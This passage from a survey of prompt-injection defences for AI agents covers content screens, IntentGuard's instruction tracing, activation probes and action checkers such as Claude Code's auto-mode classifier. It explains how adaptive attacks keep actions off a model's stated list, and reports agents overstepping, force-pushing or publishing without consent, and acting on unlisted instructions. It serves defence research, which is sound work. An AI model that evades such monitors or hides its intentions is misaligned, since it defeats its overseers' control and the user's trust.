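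Results for the same product vary widely between tests. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of injections in Shire and Kim's main test at its standard setting. In *WebAgentGuard* (2026), which tested pop-up attacks on popular websites, it caught 2%, while GPT-4.1 classified 90% of the cases correctly. *WebAgentGuard* promotes a rival detector, but the gap is too large for that to be the only explanation. Meta's model classifies text, and a deceptive pop-up may contain little that looks like an injected command.

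Shire and Kim also tested 405 attacks with disguised characters, such as look-alike letters. The disguises made little difference to the downloadable detectors. ProtectAI v2 caught 91% of the disguised attacks, compared with 86% of all injections in the main test, and Prompt Guard 2 caught 32%, compared with 37%. These kinds of disguise were well known, so the result may not hold for new ones.

The detectors did worse on harmless text about security. On 1,472 harmless prompts that discussed topics such as system prompts or vulnerabilities, ProtectAI v2 raised false alarms on 22%, Prompt Guard 2 on 15% and a third detector on 80%. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer false alarms. Among the prompts taken from public collections, the best detector they trained themselves flagged 59% of those phrased as explicit instructions and 25% of the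 rest. They then retrained it with 419 harmless examples written to resemble attacks. Its false alarm rate on similar hand-written prompts fell from 48% to 0.1%, but stayed at 31% on the prompts from public collections.

General safety filters can have the same problem. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a filter called Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. Two other filters raised no false alarms, so the fault isn't inevitable. Text with suspicious words would be rare for a hotel agent but common for a programmer's agent, which reads instructions and security documentation all day.

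There is less evidence on commercial screens, which Liu left out because they are closed services. *ContextLure* (2026), which presents a new attack, tests one, Lakera Guard. On AgentDojo, the full attack succeeded in 44.6% of cases with no defence, 16.5% with Lakera Guard and 6.2% with another detector. Under attack, agents completed 19.6% of their tasks with Lakera Guard, barely more than the 18.5% with no defence. The paper gives no sample sizes for these figures, so they are weak evidence for ranking the two detectors, but they do show that a commercial screen can let a substantial share of attacks through.

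Screens have also done well on some web tasks. *WARD* (2026) reports that attacks on a browser agent running Gemini 2.0 Pro succeeded 77% of the time without a defence, 24% with GPT-4o as a screen, and 3% with the specialised model from *WebAgentGuard*. A defensive system prompt only reduced the rate to 75%, which suggests that general warnings may not help much. However, Anthropic's probe attaches its warning to a particular suspicious result, and newer models may be more likely to act on it.

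Near-perfect scores may reflect weak attacks more than an effective screen. *Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a simple pair of filters, one on what the agent sends to its tools and one on what comes back. With these filters in place, attacks on four public benchmarks either never succeeded or succeeded at the lowest rate. The paper's full title raises the question of whether such firewalls are enough or the field needs stronger benchmarks.

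### Injections that read like ordinary work

OpenAI argued in March 2026 that screens usually miss injections written like social engineering, which give the agent a plausible reason to act. The harmful part of such a message may be a false claim about who approved a request or where some information belongs. To recognise it, a screen would have to determine whether the claim is true, and the text often doesn't contain the information needed to do that.

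The office email that worked in half of the tests looked like a follow-up to a real meeting and mixed routine work with a request involving an employee's personal details. The user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source on a process for new employees, so the request seemed to fit the task. A defence that relied on malicious text looking out of place would miss it. The email also said that the assistant had authorisation, but a screen can't verify this from the email alone because only the user could have given it.

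Giving the screen more context has produced modest results so far. Liu gave two general-purpose models the user's request along with each tool result, and they caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors. Both were small models from 2024, and a current one would probably do better. When Liu passed the request to Sheltron, one of the small classifiers, its false positive rate on harmless τ-bench results rose from 4% to 70%, though its makers had not documented that use. Even knowing exactly what the user asked for would not settle every case. For example, a request to compare hotels doesn't show whether a review's claim about noise at night is true.

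OpenAI therefore recommends designing systems so that a successful deception does limited damage. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who will sometimes believe a dishonest customer, so the employer caps the refunds each worker can give. Willison goes further, calling a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" because an attacker will search for the 1% that works and needs to succeed only once. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

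A screen is only one layer of defence, but it still makes attacks harder. An attacker who has to try 100 times needs more pages and more visits from agents, and gives the defender more chances to notice. Screens also improve with use. Gavish describes how Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variants of each one to retrain its classifiers. In urgent cases, staff can act faster by adding a simple pattern within the existing rules. An attack that worked last month may then fail, and the attacker has to invent another.

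Crude attacks are also worth stopping. Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected, 99% try to override the model's task directly, which is the kind of text screens recognise best. This figure overstates how common crude attacks are, because the researchers searched for phrases of that kind.

Both points are reasons to use a screen, but not to rely on one. Google seems to agree. Parker concedes that Chrome's classifier "cannot flag everything", and Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, does not include it among the three core pillars of Chrome's defence against injection, which are a check on each action, limits on sites, and human oversight.

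Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension show how much the quality of the extra safeguards matters. In November 2025, Anthropic ran an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The extension's original safeguards reduced the rate only to 7.6%, but improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic had upgraded both the classifiers and the way the system steers the model after a classifier flags something, so the tests don't show how much of the improvement came from better detection and how much from better warnings.

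Newer models resist more attacks on their own. Anthropic later reported an attack success rate below 0.08% for its browser configuration with Opus 4.8, again in its own tests. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. But in a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

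## Tracing which instructions the model intends to follow

A content screen flags injected instructions whether or not the agent would have obeyed them. Many of its alarms are unnecessary, because the model often ignores the injection and finishes the user's task. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, argue that planted instructions matter only if the model intends to follow them. A defence should therefore find out which instructions the model is about to follow and where each one came from. They built such a defence, IntentGuard, at the chip company NVIDIA. (Another defence with the same name checks proposed actions against the user's request.)

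The central component is an instruction-following intent analyser, which takes a model and its input and returns every instruction in the input that the model intends to follow. Each item should match a passage of the input. If a user asks an agent to summarise an email in which a professor tells students how to submit their homework, a detector of instruction-like text might flag the email, but the analyser should return only the user's request for a summary. Kang and colleagues reason that a perfect analyser exists in principle, since any model that follows instructions must determine which parts of its input to act on. That process is hard to observe from outside the model.

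### Matching each instruction to its source

IntentGuard labels each segment of the input as trusted or untrusted. In the simplest case, the developer's and user's messages are trusted and everything a tool returns is untrusted. The model lists the instructions it intends to follow, and software then searches the input for each one. If a match overlaps an untrusted segment, the software either alerts the user and waits for confirmation (alert mode) or masks the passage and runs the model again (recovery mode).

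The search has to tolerate small differences, because the model may change capitals or formatting when it repeats an instruction. The software compares the instruction with a sliding window of input text that is half the instruction's length and moves forward by an eighth of that length each time. For a 24-word instruction, it compares 12 words at a time and moves three words between comparisons. The similarity score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the words in the window and the instruction overlap, ignoring order and repetition. In common implementations, a window scores 1 if all its words appear in the instruction, so a half-length window can still match. The software joins all the windows that score at least 0.7 and treats them as the instruction's source.

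Kang and colleagues compared the passages this search found with the true ones. The overlap between the two, divided by the total text covered by either, was between 0.97 and 0.99 for every window size and threshold tested. A search that compared meanings instead of words gave almost the same attack success rate but took over three times as long. Word matching works well because the model usually repeats the instruction almost exactly, so this method would probably do worse if the model paraphrased or translated the instruction.

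Suppose the planted hotel review tells the agent to email the user's calendar to a stranger, and the model intends to comply. The model's list then contains the user's request and the instruction to send the email. The software finds the request in the user's message and the email instruction in the review. In recovery mode, it masks the planted passage and reruns the model, which can still use the rest of the page to compare hotels.

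The method doesn't require the model to know who wrote an instruction, which is useful because models often get this wrong. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal representations and found that text that sounded like a user registered as the user's even when it was labelled as a tool result. Across 1,000 simulated attempts to steal data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest. A confused model might list the planted instruction as one of the user's, but the software would still find it in the review.

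### Getting the model to list its intentions

IntentGuard relies on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning often reveals which instructions the model is following, but software can't reliably extract them from free prose. Telling the model in the system prompt to list these instructions doesn't always produce a consistent format. Kang and colleagues therefore have the software write parts of the reasoning, and the model continues from there.

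At the start, the software writes a sentence committing the model to repeat the instructions it needs to follow, then begins a list. Language models tend to continue text coherently, so the model fills it in.

The model may change its plan while it reasons, so IntentGuard intervenes again at the end. The first time the model produces the marker that closes its reasoning, IntentGuard replaces the marker with text that makes the model revise its list of instructions. This also prevents an attacker from avoiding the check by getting the model to stop reasoning early. By default, IntentGuard traces every instruction in either the original or the revised list.

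The prompt also includes a worked demonstration in which a user asks for a lunch appointment and the calendar data contains a planted request to email someone else. The example model's first list contains only the appointment. Partway through its reasoning, it decides to send the email too and adds that to its final list. This teaches the model to disclose a change of plan so that the software can block the planted request. Kang and colleagues also tried a demonstration of the format alone and one in which the model rejects the planted request. All three produced usable lists, but the first gave the best protection against adaptive attacks.

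The model writes its lists and chooses its action in the same run. This adds few tokens and helps accuracy, because a reasoning model may decide differently each time it runs. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed AgentDojo tasks up to the point where the agent reads an injection, then let it continue several times. With reasoning switched on, the agent made the same decision about whether to obey in two runs from the same point in 65% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and tasks. If the model were asked about its intentions in a separate run, its answer could therefore differ from what it does in the run where it acts.

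### Results against four kinds of attack

Kang and colleagues tested IntentGuard in recovery mode with two open models, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20B, on AgentDojo and Mind2Web. They used four kinds of attack:

- Template attacks insert the malicious instruction into fixed wording.
- Beam search automatically tries many variants and keeps the most promising.
- GCG uses the model's own gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, to optimise a string of text.
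- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the injection repeatedly, using the agent's reasoning and actions as feedback.

The attacks were adapted to each defence. Against IntentGuard, the PAIR attacker tried to make the model carry out the action without including it in its lists. The table gives attack success rates for the template attacks and for PAIR, the strongest attack.

| Benchmark and model | Attack | No defence | PromptArmor | IntentGuard |
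|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B | Template | 46.8% | 25.9% | 4.3% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B | PAIR | 72.3% | 65.9% | 9.2% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-oss-20B | Template | 49.1% | 27.8% | 5.1% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-oss-20B | PAIR | 73.1% | 67.1% | 10.4% |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3-32B | Template | 46.2% | 25.1% | 5.2% |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3-32B | PAIR | 100.0% | 67.2% | 8.5% |
| Mind2Web, gpt-oss-20B | Template | 48.3% | 26.6% | 6.1% |
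| Mind2Web, gpt-oss-20B | PAIR | 72.6% | 66.1% | 10.9% |

IntentGuard also helped agents complete more of their tasks under attack. With Qwen3-32B on AgentDojo, agents under PAIR attack completed 68.7% with IntentGuard, 46.4% with no defence and 43.2% with PromptArmor.

The comparison probably understates how well PromptArmor can perform. To keep the test even, Kang and colleagues used the agent's own model as PromptArmor's checker, but PromptArmor does much better with a stronger one. It is fairer to conclude that these two small models were much better at listing their own instructions than at detecting injections.

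The beam search and GCG results are weak evidence. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-32B, each attack succeeded in 3.9% of cases, less often than the templates. An attacker who can optimise an injection can also use a template, so an optimised attack that does worse than the templates was probably not optimised well. The PAIR results are therefore more informative.

IntentGuard raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 97 tasks or on 440 Mind2Web tasks when there were no attacks. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3% based on the AgentDojo result, or about 0.7% based on the Mind2Web result. The benchmarks may also contain few of the cases that would cause false alarms. IntentGuard by design flags any instruction it finds in a document, so a user who wants the agent to work through an emailed to-do list has to mark the email as trusted.

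Utility fell in only one of the four settings, from 84% to 81% for Qwen3-32B on Mind2Web. There were no false alarms, so masking can't have caused the drop. The interventions may have disturbed the model's reasoning, or the drop may be due to chance, since three points is only about 13 tasks.

### Actions missing from the list

IntentGuard can't trace an instruction that the model follows but doesn't list. To measure how often this happens, Kang and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B's lists with its actions on AgentDojo under the PAIR attack. Their figures cover both the users' instructions and the planted ones.

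| | Not on the list | On the list |
|---|---|---|
| Not carried out | 64.5% | 5.3% |
| Carried out | 10.9% | 19.3% |

The lists matched the model's behaviour for 83.8% of instructions. For another 5.3%, the model listed the instruction but didn't carry it out because it called the tool incorrectly. For the other 10.9%, the model acted on an instruction it hadn't listed.

The 10.9% figure understates the problem, because most of the matches are instructions that the model neither listed nor followed. More than a third of the instructions it did follow (10.9 out of 30.2) were missing from the list. The figures don't separate planted instructions from users' own, so they don't give a miss rate for injections. However, unlisted instructions could account for most or all of the 9.2% of attacks that still succeeded.

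These failures show that the model's written list is an incomplete record of what it will do, at least when an attacker is trying to keep instructions off it. They don't refute the premise, since the model must have acted on the planted instruction in some sense.

Experiments by Jia and colleagues, which did not test IntentGuard, help explain why a single list at the start isn't enough. They measured how much of the variation in whether an agent obeyed an injection depended on its situation when it read the injection, and how much on what it wrote afterwards. For Qwen3-8B, the situation at reading accounted for 91% of the variation without reasoning and 62% with it. On the banking tasks, 66% of the variation was settled at reading, 78% after the first 30% of the reasoning, and 87% after 70%.

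A list at the start therefore comes before the model has fully decided which instructions to follow. IntentGuard's own results fit this pattern. PAIR attacks succeeded about 30% of the time with only the starting intervention, under 20% with only the final one, and under 10% with both.

Sometimes the reasoning shows no sign that the agent will follow an injection. In one banking case from Jia and colleagues, an injection asked the agent to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent hadn't mentioned the password or the injected text, yet it went on to change the password. So did all four reruns from that point. Six monitoring models read the reasoning up to the same point, and all put the chance of compliance near zero. IntentGuard's second list comes later, so it might have caught this injection.

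Most agents that obeyed an injection discussed it early in their reasoning, but so did nearly half of those that resisted. A monitor that only checks whether the reasoning mentions an injection will therefore raise many false alarms. IntentGuard avoids some of these by checking only for instructions the model intends to follow.

Another weakness is that a model can mistake planted text for its own earlier reasoning, and may then not recognise it as an instruction to list. Ye and colleagues tested attacks exploiting this confusion against agents that were summarising a web page, and 56% to 70% succeeded, depending on the model. Standard injections succeeded in at most 2% of cases on every model except gpt-oss-20B, where the rate was 26%.

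Both models used to test IntentGuard are small by current standards, and the results may not carry over to others. The effect of reasoning also varies by model. In Jia and colleagues' tests, turning reasoning on reduced the attack success rate from 42% to 32% for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 62% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

To use IntentGuard, developers also need to be able to read the model's full reasoning and write part of it. Many web agents run on commercial models whose interfaces allow neither, so their developers can't add IntentGuard, though the companies that run the models could.

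That company could also train the model to analyse instructions without intervention, as Kang and colleagues suggest. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) describes a related method that trains models to reason about each instruction in turn. Averaged over ten attacks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way resisted 94.9% of direct injections, up from 18.8%.

### What the hotel review could still do

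IntentGuard has nothing to trace if the review contains no instruction. For example, a false claim that the other two hotels are noisy at night could change the agent's booking. Kang and colleagues criticise rule-based defences for missing misinformation and phishing links planted in an email summary. IntentGuard can catch these if the planted text instructs the model to include them, but not if the model includes them because it treats the text as reliable.

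Some injections fall between an instruction and a false claim. For example, a hotel review might describe an extra step as a normal part of booking there. The model could treat this step as part of the user's request and list "compare three hotels and book one" as the only instruction it intends to follow. The software would trace that instruction to the user.

The search could also make the opposite mistake and raise a false alarm. If a hotel's page invites visitors to book a room for under 150 euros, its wording may be close enough to the user's request to match. The software would then attribute the user's own instruction to an untrusted segment and mask part of the page. This is probably uncommon, since Mind2Web's tasks come from real websites and produced no false alarms.

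### Reading intent from activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Kang and colleagues suggest that an intent analyser could read these instead of what the model writes. Most research so far uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

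Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. On new attacks, agent instructions and types of task, the probes achieved AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98. However, they detect whether the latest tool result contains an injection, not whether the model will follow it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, cite a result from that work that shows the difference. The probe for Qwen3-8B flagged 634 turns that contained injections, and in 47.0% of them the model recognised the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action.

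Dong and colleagues use the probe to decide when to intervene. If its score passes a threshold, the software starts the model's reasoning with a short warning against injected instructions, and does the same for the next three turns. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. When there were no attacks, Qwen3-8B completed 69.1% of tasks with this method, 65.6% with no intervention, and 54.3% when the software added the warning at every turn. Like IntentGuard, the method writes part of the model's reasoning, but it tries to change the model's decision instead of recording it.

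Gupta and Tembey compared methods that detect an injection with methods that reflect its influence. They ran five methods on 2,000 attacks for each of two models, then measured how well each method distinguished successful attacks, and separately failed attacks, from 1,000 harmless inputs. The table gives the AUROCs for three of the five. Attention Tracker measures whether the model's attention has shifted away from the trusted instruction. PIShield is a probe trained to tell injected inputs from clean ones.

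| Method | Qwen3.6-35B, successful attacks | Qwen3.6-35B, failed attacks | Gemma 4 26B, successful attacks | Gemma 4 26B, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield was best at detecting attacks that failed anyway. One likely reason is that obvious injections are easy to recognise and refuse, while subtle ones produce a weaker signal but have more influence. Attention Tracker comes closer to measuring what IntentGuard is designed to identify, which is the instructions the model intends to follow. The test covers only two fairly small models and one prompt format.

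In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a probe to predict whether a model will follow an injected instruction. A model's attention heads are the components that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. For each head, BASIS computes the ratio I / (I + D), where I is the attention on the developer's instruction and D is the attention on the data. One probe uses these ratios to predict whether the input contains an injection. The probe that predicts obedience is trained only on attacks. BASIS rejects the input only if both probes' scores exceed their thresholds.

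Qin and colleagues tested this on sentiment classification with Qwen3-8B, using 500 attacks against each of six prompts. The first probe alone rejected every attack that the model would have resisted. With both probes, BASIS rejected between 0% and 12.4% of those attacks, depending on the prompt. At most 3.8% of attacks got through and succeeded. BASIS is the closest activation-based counterpart to IntentGuard's premise. However, the tasks involved no tools, and an agent that resists an injection at first may still follow it at a later step.

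High probe scores can be misleading. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, applied Dong and colleagues' training method to six open models. On the standard test, a classifier could reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 from text lengths and position in the conversation, without any activations. When the researchers removed only the injection from a conversation, the standard probes still flagged a median of 80% of cases. The probes also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an injection.

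Adding such cases to the training data reduced these rates to 17% and 11%. In applications that the probes hadn't been trained on, false alarms stayed low. But at the default threshold, the new probes caught only 58% of injections written as plain text, while the standard probes caught 95%.

Accurately detecting that a model is treating text as an instruction doesn't provide a way to stop it from obeying. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) could tell from Qwen-2.5-7B's activations whether it was treating text as an instruction or as data. Altering that signal in earlier layers never changed which tool the model chose, but altering it in later layers changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, a correction based on previous successful and failed attacks reduced the attack success rate from 34.6% to 21.2%. Corrections learned in one setting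 did little in others, and a fixed correction didn't help against adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-8B.

All these methods need access to the model's internals, as *DriftNet* (2026) points out, so developers can't use them on closed models. As a partial solution, Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B process transcripts from other models, and a probe on its activations detected injections about as well as those models' own probes. This could warn a closed agent that it has read an injection, but another model's activations can't show whether the agent will obey it.

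Another option is to infer intent from behaviour. *AttriGuard* (2026) tries to establish what caused each tool call without relying on the model's own account. Jia and colleagues paused an agent partway through its reasoning, let it continue four times, and had a second model judge whether the tool calls followed a planted instruction. With GPT-5 as the judge, this predicted what the agent would do almost as well as was possible at that point in its reasoning. GPT-4o did much worse because it often couldn't tell planted actions from requested ones. Each check requires several extra runs of the agent. Continuing for more than one turn also requires a safe copy of the websites and accounts involved, which is hard to build for the open web.

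## Checking each proposed action against the request

An action checker is a separate model that approves or blocks each tool call before it runs, based on whether the call fits the user's request. It doesn't need to find the injection. It also doesn't need access to the agent's reasoning or activations, so developers can add one to an agent that runs on a closed commercial model.

The central design choice is what the checker may read. If it reads the same web pages as the agent, the same planted text can mislead it, but if it reads too little, it can't tell a legitimate payment from a fraudulent one.

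### What the checker may read

As Parker describes it, Chrome's User Alignment Critic is a separate model, built with Gemini, that runs after the planning model has chosen an action. It receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, and it checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. For the hotel agent, the metadata might show a proposed payment on a certain site. If the Critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which tries a different plan. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

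Parker concedes that the Critic has less context than the planning model, but argues that it also has a simpler job. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives figures for how often the Critic makes mistakes, so evidence on accuracy has to come from other checkers.

The best-documented check of this kind is the classifier in auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that replaces most requests for the user's approval. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including their arguments. Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier's input because injections arrive in them. It also removes the agent's own prose, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action.

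Two earlier checkers examine more information. Task Shield, from 2024, tests whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's goals. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's 2025 security toolkit LlamaFirewall, also examines the agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has changed. Reasoning can reveal a hijacking before any harmful action, but a hijacked agent may leave the hijacking out of its reasoning. Jia and colleagues saw an agent change a password, though halfway through its reasoning it had not mentioned doing so. A checker that ignores the reasoning would still receive the tool call that changes the password.

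Anthropic tested the classifier with several sets of inputs. The classifier did worse on real cases of agents overstepping when it also read the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to influence the decision. When the classifier read only tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

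This design works only if the remaining inputs are trustworthy. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode by putting instructions in the agent's system prompt that led it to propose particular calls. When the same instructions appeared in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. That is reasonable if the user wrote the instructions, but a user might paste text from a web page, and the classifier would presumably give that text the same authority.

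The current classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, so the design assumes that no attacker can edit that file. But Anthropic has the classifier ignore any of its own policy settings stored in a project's folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise set its own permissions.

A web page can still reach the checker indirectly. The agent writes the arguments of its tool calls after reading the page, so a hijacked agent can pass on text that the attacker chose. Parker claims only that the web can't poison the Critic "directly".

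### Arguments of unknown origin

This protection also often prevents the checker from determining where an argument came from. In Anthropic's example, the agent proposes an action on a job called "abc123", which the user never mentioned. The agent may have found that name in a search or made it up, and the classifier receives the same tool call either way. The hotel agent's payment details raise the same problem, since an account number from the hotel's booking page looks the same as one from a planted review.

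Some of Claude Code's rules take this gap into account. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier blocks a command to force-delete a folder if it names the folder only through a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation the classifier reads. The agent can retry with the actual path written out.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how withholding tool results affects a checker's decisions. They recorded the actions that three coding agents proposed, labelled each one as inside or outside the permitted scope, and had nine models judge 227 of them. Some of these actions cancelled jobs on a shared system. A cancellation command may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. Even with the permitted scope spelled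 out, the checkers approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without the tool results, compared with 4% when they could read them.

The tool results helped only when the checkers were given the rules. With the users' original, vaguer requests, the checkers approved 58% of all out-of-scope actions without tool results and 62% with them. A tool result showing that a job belongs to a colleague doesn't help a checker that hasn't been told colleagues' jobs are off limits. The study put no injected text in the checkers' input, so it measures the benefit of reading tool results but not the risk.

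A safer way to fill the gap is to give the checker facts that ordinary software has established. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and tells the classifier. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted, because the destination can determine whether the upload is routine or a leak (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

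### How auto mode reaches a decision

Most actions never reach the classifier. In the version that Anthropic described in March 2026, each action goes through up to three tiers:

1. Claude Code immediately allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and anything covered by the user's own standing permissions.
2. It allows changes to files inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse through version control.
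3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere.

Standing permissions could defeat the system, because a user who allows every shell command exempts the most dangerous actions from review. Auto mode therefore suspends permissions broad enough to run arbitrary code. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of those rules were that broad. The second tier also carries a risk. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier stress test in which many actions that changed something bypassed the classifier.

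The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only "block" or "allow" and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it answers "allow", the action runs. If it answers "block", the same model reads the same input again and reasons before deciding. Because only the final instruction differs, the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

The classifier's instructions tell it to judge what an action would really do, however the agent has packaged it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. It treats several commands joined together as one action.

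The classifier then compares the action with a list of block rules. The March version had more than twenty, covering irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside, weakening security settings and interfering with other people's work. By default, it trusted only the project the user was working on, but the user could add other services. The classifier next applies exceptions, which allow harmless actions that match a block rule, such as installing a software package that the project already lists. Finally, it checks whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action relates to the user's goal.

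In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and proposed publishing it on a public code-sharing site instead. The user wanted to share the report, but nobody had authorised making it public. Auto mode blocked the action and asked the user what to do next.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, it ended the run if no user was available. According to the current documentation, an unattended run continues without carrying out the blocked action. Letting the run continue avoids wasting a long job because of false alarms, but it gives a hijacked agent more attempts.

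For large tasks, the main agent often starts and instructs other agents, called subagents. The main agent's instructions take the place of the user's message in a subagent's conversation, so a classifier that trusts user messages would treat instructions from a hijacked main agent as genuine authorisation. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while the user's real request is still available for comparison. It also checks each action the subagent takes, and reviews the work at the end in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If this final review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a warning attached.

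### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of agents overstepping, and 1,000 artificial attempts to exfiltrate data. The counts below are calculated from Anthropic's percentages.

| | Ordinary calls blocked, of 10,000 | Overstepping actions missed, of 52 | Exfiltration attempts missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 850 (8.5%) | about 3 (6.6%) | 18 (1.8%) |
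| Both stages | 40 (0.4%) | about 9 (17%) | 57 (5.7%) |

The second stage removes 810 false alarms, but it also lets through five or six overstepping actions and 39 exfiltration attempts that the filter had flagged. This trade-off is probably worthwhile for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls. With the filter alone, which wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless calls, a session of 200 such calls would have about 17 false blocks. With both stages, the rate falls to 0.4%, though the session still has a 55% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent. A false block usually leads to only one retry, because the agent can look for another way to do the task.

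The 17% miss rate rests on so few cases that its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also come only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any overstepping that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same cases to tune the fast filter and choose the classifier's inputs, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new cases.

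As with content screens, most alarms will be false if overstepping is rare. If one call in 1,000 oversteps, the classifier would correctly block about eight of 10,000 calls and wrongly block about 40.

None of the three sets measures how well the classifier stops web injections. The exfiltration set comes closest, but an attacker who knew the classifier's rules might choose quite different actions. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch overeager agents and honest mistakes, reasoning that a dangerous action should be blocked whatever caused it. Anthropic has since had outside testers attack auto mode and has compared it with human reviewers.

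### Consent stretched too far

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged what the user had consented to. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent proposed a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that single approval as permission for the new action too.

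Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's prompt, but every change did more harm than good. The current rules for user approval are stricter. To lift a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" isn't enough. An approval normally covers one action, unless the user says it is a standing one. A prohibition such as "don't push" stays in force until the user withdraws it, but the classifier can lose it if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets outside, even if the user asks, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

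Yang and colleagues found that the request often doesn't contain the rule the checker needs, which is a more basic problem. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 software maintenance tasks, each with a fixed list of things the agent was allowed to change. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent is allowed to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves.

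In these runs, the checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. Their block rates for out-of-scope and authorised actions did not differ significantly. However, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so most of the mistaken approvals were due more to missing information than to bad judgement.

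The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had each product's checker judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
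| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

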